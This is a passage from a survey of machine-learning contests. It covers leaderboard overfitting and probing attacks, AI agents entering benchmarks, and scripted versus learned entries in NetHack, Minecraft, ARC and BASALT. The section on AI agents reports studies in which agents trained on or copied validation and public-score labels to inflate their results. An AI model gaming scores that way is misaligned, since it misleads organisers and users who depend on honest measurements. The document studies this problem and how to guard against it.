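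Rounding the scores hides the effect of changing one answer, but the majority vote can still work because it needs only a rough idea of whether a file got more than half the answers right. Blum and Hardt proved that it works even when the reported scores are off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ labels, which is 0.016 for 4,000 labels. Kaggle was rounding to 0.00001, which would start to interfere with the vote only on test sets of more than ten billion examples.

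Whitehill measured how rounding affects a version of his attack designed for contests that score only an unknown part of the test set. He simulated 2,048 examples in three categories, with only 512 of the examples counting toward the score, and compared the labels he inferred with the true ones. Guessing would get 33.3% right.

| Decimal places in the reported score | Labels inferred correctly |
|---|---|
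| 5 | 93.6% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 1 | 38.8% |

Rounding hard enough to stop the attack would also hide most of the progress that honest entrants make.

Blum and Hardt's own proposal, the Ladder, shows a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's best reported score by more than a step size chosen by the organisers. The leaderboard rounds the new score to the nearest step. If the submission falls short, the leaderboard repeats the old score. With a step of 0.01, an entrant at 0.70 whose next submission scores 0.706 still sees 0.70, while one whose submission scores 0.723 sees 0.72.

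This leaves the attacker with about seven useful files for the majority vote instead of 350. The tenth random file has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. Summed over 700 random files, these chances give only about seven records, or fewer if each record has to beat the previous one by a full step. When Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to keep only the record-setting files, the vote's public score was inflated by no more than the luck of the best random file would explain.

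They also proved a general guarantee. However cleverly an entrant uses the feedback, the error in the best reported score is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of submissions, $k$, appears in the error bound only inside a logarithm, so increasing it has little effect, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. The bound assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the test data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds.

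A good step size is hard to choose before a contest, so Blum and Hardt also gave a version that sets its own. It compares each new submission with the previous best on every example, and reports an improvement only if it is larger than the standard error of the difference. They reran a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality this way, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The rankings barely changed, with only a few swaps among the top ten. Most of those ten were too close to tell apart anyway, because only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader after a correction for multiple comparisons.

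### How much overfitting real contests show

Blum and Hardt found little overfitting to correct in that photo contest, and the largest study of the question suggests that this is normal. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If entrants had been fitting their entries to the public labels, the public scores would have been better than the private ones.

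For the most part, competitors did not overfit to the public labels. The study looked most closely at 34 contests scored by accuracy, including one with 35,247 submissions. In nearly all of them, submissions that did better on the public labels did correspondingly better on the private ones. The average gap between the two scores was mostly within two percentage points, and the public score was higher about as often as the private one.

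Five contests had larger gaps, and each had an obvious defect. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. In another, the test set's roughly 4,000 recordings came from only seven people. The other three had a public or private test set with between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

Roelofs and colleagues found traces of overfitting among the best entries. In one of the four largest accuracy contests, the top 10% of submissions did about one percentage point worse on the private labels than on the public ones. They also calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce a gap as large as the one they saw. Improbably large gaps were most common among the top 10% and least common among teams' first submissions, as one would expect if teams were slowly adapting to the leaderboard. But with test sets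 this large, a statistically significant gap can still be too small to matter.

TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models, provides similar evidence. Teams submitted repeatedly to a test server, but *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) found that their test scores were not significantly better than their scores on data held back from them.

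All of this is consistent with the attacks. The majority vote works because its files' scores differ only by luck, so selecting the best files just selects the lucky ones. Ordinary entrants submit models that differ in real quality, often by much more than chance would produce, so their best scores mostly reflect better models. Blum and Hardt add that a team that responds only when a submission clearly beats its previous best is in effect applying the Ladder to its own submissions.

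Voting over random files also gains less when there are more public labels. The contest with 35,247 submissions had 249,344 of them. By the formula above, a majority vote of 700 random files would score only 51.2% there.

A study of averages could also miss a lone attacker, because the random files have no systematic gap between their public and private scores. Only the final vote does, and it would be one outlier among thousands. So the Kaggle evidence shows that ordinary competing rarely overfits a leaderboard, but it doesn't rule out occasional attacks. An attack would make little difference to who wins the prize if the private test set is large and fresh, because the attacker's score falls back to chance there. In such a contest, probing is an unlikely explanation for a surprising win, and leaks or other methods deserve more suspicion.

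### AI agents that submit hundreds of entries

The Kaggle study covers contests up to 2019, when people wrote the entries. An AI agent (a language model that writes and runs code on its own) can try hundreds of models and might adapt to a leaderboard much faster than people can.

So far, agents that see only scores seem to behave much like the human entrants. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus improve models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds, and one of the tasks was training a reward model. After each round the agent learned its score on a validation set it could not open. These scores stayed close to the results on further data that played no part in the search, on all eight datasets.

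A repeat of the experiment used a stricter form of the Ladder, which reported only whether the agent's new model had beaten its best one. The agent did as well as before, or slightly better, on every dataset. Exact scores, which the log-loss attack depends on, were evidently of little use to an agent working honestly.

Bertran and colleagues attribute the lack of overfitting to how briefly a good solution can be described. They had a model summarise each improved strategy in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the validation scores. In 38 of 41 cases the fresh agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. Few strategies can be described in 32 tokens, and a summary that short can hold little information about the quirks of thousands of validation labels. Rebuilding the majority vote,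 by contrast, would require a list of which of the 700 random files had scored above half, and its whole advantage comes from that list.

When the agents could open the validation data and had instructions to maximise the score at all costs, they began training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, found that agents also do this under milder instructions. They put the labels for the public score in the agents' working files and had a simulated user keep asking for a better score. In 403 of 1,326 runs the agent exploited the labels, usually by copying them or training on them, and more capable agents tended to do it more often. In a follow-up test, an explicit warning in the instructions cut the rate from 100% to 8.3%. The experiment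 is weak evidence about leaderboard attacks, because these agents read the labels directly rather than inferring them from scores, but it suggests that organisers should not rely on agents to hold back.

Some apparent overfitting by agents has turned out to be measurement error. Earlier studies had found that agents working on Kaggle tasks improved for a while and then got worse. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues reproduced this decline in *AIRA2* (2026) with agents that graded themselves on validation splits they chose themselves. Lucky splits and bugs in the grading code produced false improvements, which the search then built on. With fixed splits and hidden labels, the decline disappeared, and after 72 hours the agents ranked on average at the 76th percentile of the human leaderboards, compared with the 56th without these safeguards. Picking the final entry by its score on fresh data,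 rather than by the score the agents had been trying to improve, made almost no difference, which suggests that the agents had not overfitted the score they were working on. The researchers caution that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

The least reassuring recent result comes from *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026), which studies leaderboards that report several scores at once. Allouah and Duchi used the two-model version of the majority vote to attack stored results from four language model benchmarks, each made up of several tasks. Random rules assigned each question to one of two language models, and the final entry followed the majority of the rules that had done well. They made 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on the fourth. They then counted false winners, which are final entries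 that beat every genuine model on the leaderboard questions but not on questions held back.

When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, an average of 48.5% of the attacks produced a false winner. When it showed the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task, the average was 95.2%. On one benchmark, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99.2%. No attack produced an entry that came first on the held-back questions.

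The Ladder relies on records being rare. With ten task scores and many ways to weight them, far more submissions are the best at something than with a single score, and each one that the leaderboard reports gives the attacker another useful vote. Allouah and Duchi proved that, in the worst case, on the order of $\log k$ separate scores are enough to make the required test data grow with $\sqrt{k}$ again. On one benchmark, requiring an improvement of more than half a percentage point cut false winners from 56.0% to 8.4% with a single score, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with separate ones.

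These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. Organisers who expect agents to enter can lower the risk by showing only the overall score until the contest closes. They can also refuse entries that relied on test scores. According to *Pro² Agent* (2026), the official leaderboard of MLE-bench, which tests agents on 75 past Kaggle contests, excludes such entries.

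## Hand-written programs in contests meant for learning

A program that learned nothing can win a contest even when the data are clean and the leaderboard is well guarded, because its programmers can write its rules by hand. In 2021, scripted entries beat learned ones in NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers had turned into a test for reinforcement learning. In a Minecraft contest that year, teams allowed to write rules by hand scored about ten times as high as teams that were not.

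### From pure rules to end-to-end learning

Most entries mix scripting and learning. At one extreme, programmers write every rule. At the other is end-to-end learning, in which a single trained network takes in what the game shows and chooses every command. Hybrids lie in between, and the two 2021 contests produced several kinds:

| Entry | Game | Written by hand | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend | NetHack | Everything | Nothing |
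| X3 (open track) | Minecraft | Everything except chopping trees | Chopping trees |
| RAPH | NetHack | Exploring, eating, handling items, and when to do each | Fighting |
| WinOrGoHome (open track) | Minecraft | A menu of 20 actions and a detailed reward | Which action to take |
| KakaoBrain | NetHack | How commands are grouped, and rewards for certain characters | Which command to give |
| Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 | NetHack | Little beyond the design of the network | Which command to give |

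(Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 was a team name, unrelated to OpenAI's later model.)

### The NetHack Challenge

To win NetHack, a player has to descend through about 50 dungeon levels, retrieve an amulet and climb back out. Every game generates a new dungeon, death is final, and a winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest that invited both trained agents and hand-written bots. The organisers wanted to compare the two, so a win by a hand-written bot did not defeat their purpose.

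The organisers divided $20,000 among four tracks: best overall agent, best neural agent, best symbolic (hand-written) agent, and best entry from an academic or independent team. During development, each submission played 512 games. The top 15 entries in each track qualified for the test phase, where each team could enter three submissions, each playing 4,096 games. They ranked entries by games won, then median score, then mean score. No entry won a game, so the median score decided the ranking.

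Symbolic entries took the top three places overall. AutoAscend came first with a median of about 5,300 points, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. It was still weak by human standards. The game's wiki classes scores below 2,000 as beginner scores, while winning human games average 6.98 million.

AutoAscend keeps a detailed record of the game, including levels it has already left, and chooses what to do from a set of strategies such as exploring, fighting and healing. A strategy can take many moves, and a more urgent one can interrupt it. If a monster appears while the program is exploring, the combat strategy takes over. If the character is then badly hurt, emergency healing interrupts the fight.

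Each strategy has its own rules. In combat, the program scores 34 possible actions, such as hitting, shooting or moving in each of eight directions, and takes the highest-scoring one. For food, it first eats fresh, safe corpses until full, then eats its rations when hungry. If it is fainting with hunger, it prays, but at most once every 500 turns. The team took the damage formulas from NetHack's code and wiki.

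Hambro and colleagues think these routines explain the result. A programmer can write a routine called "Find Minetown" that makes the character look for that town. A network trained by trial and error has to discover such a plan from rewards that may arrive thousands of moves later, and nobody had a good way to give it the contents of the wiki.

### A neural prize for a mostly scripted entry

RAPH won the prize for neural agents, although it relied heavily on rules. Its hand-written code explored the dungeon, managed food and items, and decided which skill to use. When a monster came close enough, a trained network took over and chose among 19 actions, three of them scripted manoeuvres. Hand-written code also prepared the description of the scene that the network received.

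This was within the rules, because the track's full title required only "substantial use of a neural network". RAPH's network probably met that standard, since fighting accounts for most of the points in the game. Measuring the network's contribution would require replacing it with a hand-written fighting routine and scoring the entry again.

Because RAPH was largely scripted, the threefold gap probably understates how far learning was behind. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) report that symbolic agents outperformed neural ones by more than a factor of four. They count Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, third in the neural track, as the best agent that learned entirely from data. Neural entries had still improved a great deal, with a median nearly five times that of the organisers' 2020 system.

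### Playing for the median

NetHack assigns the player a role, and the contest rotated through the roles. Some, such as the Valkyrie, are strong from the start, while others, such as the Tourist, are fragile. One in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than 30,000, but scoring that high did not improve its rank because the contest ranked entries by median score.

If an agent plays five games and scores 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 20,000 and 60,000, its median is 3,000 and its mean is 17,200. A cautious agent that scores 3,500 every time would rank above it by median, although it never gets far in the dungeon.

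Many teams adapted to this. According to Hambro and colleagues, some entries kept their characters on the top levels, where the monsters are weaker. The winning and third-placed neural entries show signs of staying on the first level. Staying there protects weak characters but leaves them short of food, which probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation. Other entries ended a game once they reached a certain score, to save time for the remaining games.

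AutoAscend was also cautious. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes the program's overall plan as staying on the first level until the character reached experience level 8, then descending quickly. The organisers concluded that many teams had raised their scores at the expense of progress towards winning, and they recommended a different metric for future contests, though AutoAscend's caution may just have been sensible play for a weak character. Hand-written and learned entries both put score ahead of progress, so the metric does not obviously explain why the scripts won.

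### The same diamond with and without restrictions

MineRL Diamond 2021 comes closer than NetHack's tracks to showing how one team would have done under different restrictions. Each agent had 15 minutes of game time to find a diamond in a new Minecraft world, which requires first getting wood, a wooden pickaxe, stone, a stone pickaxe, iron and an iron pickaxe, in that order. An agent earned points the first time it obtained each item, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond. A run that stopped at the stone pickaxe scored 99 points, one that stopped at the iron pickaxe scored 547, and a complete run scored 1,571.

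*MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports results from two tracks with this same task. The intro track allowed any method short of modifying the game itself, while the research track banned hand-written behaviour and limited training. The top three teams in the intro track averaged 479.3 points. In the research track, the top three averaged 48.5 in the first round and 38.1 in the final round, for which the organisers retrained the entries themselves.

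Six teams made the top ten in both tracks, so part of the comparison can hold the team constant:

| Team | Intro track | Research track, first round |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 10.55 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 68.12 |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 11.08 |
| MCAgent | 323.82 | 17.70 |
| xianyu | 79.06 | 16.71 |
| PA-P | 69.50 | 54.94 |

All six teams did better without the restrictions on method, but by very different amounts. WinOrGoHome's score was 61 times higher, while PA-P's was only about a quarter higher.

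If-then rules could help with crafting. To make a wooden pickaxe, an agent must craft a table, put it down, look at it and give the right command. A person can program the last step with one line that crafts the pickaxe if the materials are there. A learning agent has to find the sequence by chance or copy it from recordings, and it gets little practice because it needs the pickaxe only once per game. The share of runs still progressing dropped sharply at this step for the research entries, but not for the best intro entry.

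For chopping down trees, however, learning worked better than hand-written rules. The agent has to recognise a tree in a small, coarse image and walk up to it, which is hard to express as rules. In the intro track, X3 therefore trained a network to chop trees and scripted everything else, including a colour filter for spotting certain blocks. The resulting agent obtained an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and a diamond in 10%.

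The tenfold gap between the tracks does not measure how much scripting helped, though. The intro winner, WinOrGoHome, used reinforcement learning throughout. It found 21 diamonds in 100 runs and beat X3's mostly scripted entry by about 200 points. Its hand-made parts were the 20 actions, the reward, and a filter that sometimes hid actions the team considered useless at that moment.

WinOrGoHome also trained for much longer. Its network learned from 625 million frames, every fourth frame of 2.5 billion, while the research track allowed eight million steps of practice, or about 450 full games. The research track also disguised the observations and commands so that people could not read them. The comparison therefore reflects the combined effect of all the restrictions. Kanervisto and colleagues name the training limit, along with the rarity of events such as crafting, as a likely reason why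 research entries found no diamonds.

### The same model with and without hand-written skills

A recent NetHack experiment better isolates the value of hand-written code. For *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote 78 skills for the game, such as exploring a level, fighting at close range and leaving a shop. They had 14 language models play with only the game's basic commands, only the skills, or both. They did not train the models on the game for this test, and they gave them information in the same format each time.

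| Average over 14 models | Basic commands | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress through the game | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Score | 83.9 | 291.0 | 318.3 |
| Deepest level reached | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

The skills nearly tripled progress and cut the cost by 86%. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with the skills and in 3% without them. The experiment may understate the value of hand-written code, because all three versions used a hand-written program that tracked the map and the character's belongings.

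Cupiał and colleagues also trained two small models on the game by reinforcement learning. Over the same number of training updates, the models with skills gained 7.2 times as much depth as those with basic commands, and those with both gained 8.6 times as much. Part of this advantage arises because one decision to use a skill can set off many moves, so a model with skills plays more of the game per update.

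In this experiment, hand-written code made learning more effective instead of replacing it. WinOrGoHome's designed actions probably helped in the same way. So when a hybrid wins, an organiser cannot assume that the learned part contributed nothing, or that it would have done well without the hand-written rules.

### Puzzles and games the programmer has not seen

Scripting works best when the programmer knows the task in advance. The AI researcher François Chollet tried to deny programmers that advantage with a collection of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the test puzzles are hidden.

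Hand-written code still won the 2020 ARC contest on Kaggle. The winner, Johan Sokrates Wind, wrote a set of grid operations, such as cropping, mirroring and recolouring. His program tried huge numbers of combinations and kept those that reproduced the example pairs. It solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles, more than any other team's entry.

Unlike AutoAscend, which was a script, the program worked out a new rule for each puzzle. But a person who had studied the published puzzles wrote its operations, and the program found the rules by brute-force search. The result was therefore weak evidence about a machine's ability to acquire new skills, which is what Chollet wanted to test.

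The test's designers tried to prevent this approach in later versions. For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, they chose puzzles that resist brute-force search. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The contest scores entries on games that entrants have not seen, so a programmer can still write general tools but not a strategy for a particular game.

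The first results suggest that this reduced the value of hand-written code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that the top three entries as of 30 June 2026 were all built around a language or vision-language model. The winning team, Tufa Labs, reported that hand-crafted tools made its model worse and that letting it improvise worked better. The third-placed entrant had built extra components for generating and comparing possible moves, but its best-scoring run used none of them.

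The second-place entry, Reki, kept a hand-written rule that steered exploratory clicks towards small, unusually coloured shapes. Reki's author made each hand-written rule like this easy to switch off, so that anyone could measure its effect.

These reports come from the teams themselves and cover a few entries. They do not contradict the NetHack experiment, whose 78 skills encode knowledge of a game that people have played for decades. Nobody could write equivalent skills for games the organisers had kept hidden.

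### Is a scripted win informative?

Organisers can defend a scripted win as an accurate measure of how well anyone can currently do the task. Kanervisto and colleagues make this case for their intro track, which they argue gives a fuller picture of which approaches work and a fairer comparison between scripted and learned agents. A strong script also helps readers judge progress in learning. For example, a hand-written NetHack program scores nearly three times as much as neural agents do, even after a fivefold improvement in those agents.

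This defence works only if the program scores about as well on new games, and AutoAscend does. Piterbarg and colleagues ran it on 109,907 new games and obtained a median score of 5,147, very close to its contest result. NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, so the program could not have relied on memorised levels.

The result should also help explain what learned programs lack. Piterbarg and colleagues tested three possible reasons why AutoAscend outperforms neural networks. AutoAscend organises its moves into strategies, while most networks do not. It has hand-written code for interpreting the screen, which a larger network might match. It also has routines for recovering from mistakes, which a network might acquire through reinforcement learning.

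The researchers modified AutoAscend to record which of its 11 strategies produced each move, and collected more than three billion moves. They then trained networks to copy the program by behavioural cloning. Some networks also learned to predict the current strategy, and chose each move with a part of the network reserved for that strategy. Each network trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor. Some were LSTMs, an older design that keeps a running memory, and larger ones added a transformer, the design behind current language models.

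| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, copying moves | 658 | 403 |
| LSTM, copying moves and strategies | 931 | 614 |
| Transformer, copying moves | 1,318 | 914 |
| Transformer, copying moves and strategies | 1,151 | 731 |
| LSTM, copying both, plus reinforcement learning | 1,551 | 972 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | 4,918 |

The strategy labels raised the LSTM's median by about half. To check whether the extra size alone explained this, the researchers enlarged the same part of the network without the labels and found no improvement. But copying the strategies lowered the transformer's score. Reinforcement learning helped the LSTM considerably and the transformer little or not at all. Each of the three explanations therefore accounts for some of the gap, at least in some networks, but even the best combination earned only about a fifth of AutoAscend's score.

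Adding more recorded games did not look like a solution either, because the copying networks' mean score levelled off at around 1,000 as the number of games rose towards 100,000. A transformer with twice as many parameters did worse than the smaller one. Piterbarg and colleagues conclude that scale alone would not close the gap. Their evidence supports this for networks that copy AutoAscend on a small computing budget, but it does not show what much larger models could do, especially those already trained on text about the game.

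So the NetHack result was informative about the state of the art, and it led to a useful study of where learning fell short. Its main weakness as evidence is that it concerns only one game. AutoAscend's rules for corpses and prayer are useless elsewhere, but organisers who want to promote reinforcement learning usually hope for a method that also works on other problems. Kanervisto and colleagues concede that the high-scoring intro entries were less interesting academically for this reason.

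Neither contest controlled for effort. The symbolic NetHack teams wrote their programs from scratch, often many thousands of lines, while most neural teams started from two systems that others had shared. A script's win shows that writing rules was the better use of one team's time on one task. Organisers can measure how far learning has come by also ranking the learned entries separately, as long as that ranking excludes or at least labels entries like RAPH.

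### NetHack and Minecraft in 2026

The 2021 scores no longer reflect what AI can do in Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four AI agents a new world and the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents divided up the work themselves and succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths.

They wrote 2,783 short programs using Mineflayer, a code library that reports a player's position, belongings and surroundings and carries out basic actions such as walking and digging. The 2021 entries had played from the screen instead. Mineflayer contains no plan for the game, but it removes the need to recognise a tree in an image, which was the part X3 could not script.

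Diamonds have also become much more common. In *EviCraft* (2026), agents that could use only what they had perceived obtained one in 72% of runs with Kimi K3.1 Pro and in 32% to 40% with several smaller models. WinOrGoHome obtained one in 21% of runs in 2021, but the *EviCraft* runs were four times as long. When the smaller models could use the game's data about the surrounding world, they obtained a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs.

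Progress in NetHack has been slower. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), AI agents played ten games at a time, reviewed what had happened, and revised a library of notes and programs for the next ten. Over 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its mean score from about 2,000 to about 6,000. The other five models improved modestly, stayed level or got worse.

These scores are not comparable with the 2021 results. The agents always played a Valkyrie, one of the easiest roles, and had an expert's guide to the game, but they could take at most 50,000 actions and two hours per game. AutoAscend's mean over all roles was 8,166 in the large set of games that Piterbarg and colleagues recorded, so it is not clear that Claude Opus 5.5 plays better than the 2021 script.

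### When the AI writes the script

The definition of scripting assumes that a human programmer writes the rules. By the tenth revision, Claude Opus 5.5 had written 2,713 lines of code for NetHack, including a controller that blocks prayer when it would be dangerous. Claude had added a rule to pray only through this controller after it bypassed the check in an earlier game and died. AutoAscend contains explicit rules of this kind, but Claude derived this one from experience.

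In *AutoHarness* (2026), the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a complete Python player for each of 16 one-player text games. It revised each program about 89 times on average, based on how well the program played. The finished programs needed no language model during play, so running them cost almost nothing. They could be classed as scripted or learned, depending on whether one considers only the finished code or also how it was developed.

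For a contest about learning, the more useful distinction is whether a program's rules came from a person or from a model that worked them out by playing, because only rules learned through play are evidence of learning. The two sources are hard to separate in practice. A model may have read about NetHack during its training, and Singh and colleagues also gave theirs a guide. They acknowledge that their experiment does not separate the value of experience from that of the extra computing time spent revising the code. They suggest testing this by giving an agent the same budget for revisions but no feedback from its games.

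## The Minecraft contests on learning from human feedback

The organisers of the two BASALT contests, held in 2021 and 2022, tried to choose tasks that nobody could solve with a script. They expected entrants to train their agents on human demonstrations or feedback. In both years, though, the winning entry relied heavily on hand-written code.

### Four tasks without a programmed reward

Entrants had to build an agent for each of four tasks in Minecraft. Only a short description in English defined success:

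| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a natural cave, without digging down from the surface, and stop inside it | 3 minutes |
| Waterfall | Make a beautiful waterfall in the mountains with a bucket of water, then move to a spot with a scenic view of it | 5 minutes |
| Animal pen | Build a pen next to a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
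| House | Build a new house in the style of the village, without harming the village, then give a brief tour of it | 12 minutes |

The agent decided for itself when to stop. On the waterfall task, whatever it saw at that moment counted as its picture.

A program can easily check whether an agent has found a diamond, but not whether a waterfall is beautiful or a house suits its village. In *BASALT a benchmark for learning from human feedback*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one of the organisers said entrants could write rewards or behaviour by hand. The team had dropped a couple of candidate tasks after trying to think of ways to solve the candidates by hand, and did not expect either approach to work well without a very large amount of time. The organiser was less sure of this for scripted behaviour than for hand-written rewards, and admitted that the tasks might be simple enough to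 script. One commenter could imagine solving the waterfall task without any machine learning, given a massive amount of work. The winners of both contests got their best scores on the waterfall task.

### Rules on method and feedback

In 2021 the organisers supplied 40 to 80 recordings of people attempting each task, along with a baseline agent trained on them by behavioural cloning. Entrants did not have to use either. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contests, suggested ways to improve on the baseline, such as having people compare two of the agent's attempts or point out moments when it should have acted differently. The rules for the second contest, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, explicitly allowed "hardcoded rules to move the player around".

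A training program could request human feedback while it ran, for up to ten hours in total across the four tasks. The organisers wanted to be able to repeat the training with hired contractors, so they required an interface that someone fluent in English could use after reading at most ten pages of instructions. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues had described such people as having less than 30 minutes of training. The contractors would work over a remote connection, which AIcrowd warned might make it hard for them to play Minecraft well. Picking the better of two videos would presumably have been easier.

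Before awarding prizes, the organisers read the leading teams' training code and ran it themselves, for up to four days on a machine with one graphics processor. They first deleted any uploaded file larger than 30 MB. A team could lose its place if its retrained agents were significantly worse than the ones it had submitted, but in 2021 no team failed the check. The retraining was meant only to catch cheating. It repeated each team's whole procedure, including any use of human data, so it could not show how much that data had helped.

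### How choices between videos became a score

The organisers recorded every agent in several new worlds. Human judges watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world and chose the better attempt or called a draw. The organisers converted these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players in online games.

TrueSkill represents an agent's skill as a bell curve. The mean is the best estimate, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. A win raises the agent's mean and lowers its opponent's, and a surprising result moves both further than an expected one. The uncertainty shrinks with more comparisons.

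*BEDD* (2023), a later paper on the contest data, explains that judges did not grade each agent separately because it is hard to value a half-completed task without something to compare it with. The organisers preferred TrueSkill to Elo, the chess rating system, because Elo compares only two players at a time and gives no estimate of uncertainty.

A rating has meaning only relative to the other agents in the pool, so the organisers had to put the four tasks on a common scale before averaging them. If $x$ is an entry's mean rating on a task, its score on that task is

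$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $x$ across all entries. The average of the four $z$ values decided the ranking.

The proposal had divided by $\sigma$ alone. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* why they added a minimum of 1 for the divisor. When all the agents behave alike, $\sigma$ is tiny, so dividing by it turns trivial differences into large scores. For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.1 and an agent's rating is 0.2 above average, its score is 2 without the minimum and 0.2 with it.

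### The three winners of 2021

About 300 people registered for the first contest, but only ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. These were the scores of the top four and the baseline:

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | mina | Cloning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.71 | −0.43 |
| Pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
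| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.21 |

KAIROS built its entry around a state machine, a hand-written program that chooses the next subtask based on the current situation. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agent handled the waterfall task. It climbed a mountain until it recognised a good location, and scripted routines then placed the water, moved the agent to a viewpoint and ended the attempt.

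Two parts of the system learned from human data. A navigation network copied how people moved in the organisers' recordings. An image classifier recognised 12 situations, such as a cave in view or open ground for building, and the state machine used its output to decide what to do. The team labelled 81,888 images by hand to train the classifier. At one image per second, that would take almost 23 hours, more than twice the limit for live feedback. The limit did not apply because the team prepared the labels in advance.

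Obsidian relied on imitation alone, with no extra labels. Its method, IQ-Learn, goes beyond behavioural cloning by using the demonstrations to estimate the long-term value of each possible action. The agent also practised in the game as it learned. Obsidian gave its network a memory of earlier moments, which helped the agent stay near its new waterfall. It used the same approach on all four tasks with only small adjustments.

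NotYourRL came closest to using a reward model. The team planned to train one on people's choices between short video clips, but ran short of time and had a program make the choices. The program always chose a clip of a human over one of the agent, a clip of the agent over one of random behaviour, and a later clip over an earlier one. The reward model predicted the chosen clip more than 80% of the time on every task. But training the agent on the reward model's output did not visibly improve it, so the team submitted an agent trained by imitation instead.

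Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but carried little information about the task. A model could often pick the good clip just by recognising that a human was playing. They think real human choices would probably have worked better. The experiment provides very little evidence about learning from preferences, because the reward model was never trained on human judgements about which attempt was better.

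None of the top three teams used live human feedback, and the organisers found that this made the entries much simpler to retrain.

### How firm the 2021 ranking was

KAIROS won almost entirely because of its score on the waterfall task. On the other three tasks it averaged −0.05, which would have put it fourth, behind obsidian (0.74), NotYourRL (0.69) and mina (0.30).

The formula's minimum of 1 also helped KAIROS. Across the ten teams and the baseline, the published scores have a standard deviation of 1.00 for waterfalls, 0.75 for pens, 0.55 for caves and only 0.09 for houses. The minimum therefore took effect on the last three tasks and made them count for less. Dividing the published scores by these standard deviations gives the results under the formula in the original proposal, which would have put obsidian first with 1.28, followed by NotYourRL with 0.85, mina with 0.65 and KAIROS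 with 0.48.

The proposal's formula isn't necessarily better, because the agents' house ratings differed so little that the formula would mostly have magnified noise. But the victory of hybrid systems over imitation depended on the choice of formula.

The judging was also noisy. An agent's rating on one task typically had an uncertainty of about 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the difference between two final scores has an uncertainty of about 0.5, but first and third place were only 0.12 apart. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a second round of judging might have reordered the top three. Milani and colleagues report that 80% of the judges' answers that year were draws.

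### KAIROS without its learned navigation

After the contest, KAIROS ran a comparison that comes close to a feedback ablation. Goecks and colleagues replaced the navigation network with a routine that explored at random and left the rest of the agent almost unchanged. They called this version "engineered" and the original "hybrid". Seven people made 268 comparisons between these two versions, a purely cloned agent and recordings of humans. For the question of which agent did the task best, the TrueSkill ratings were:

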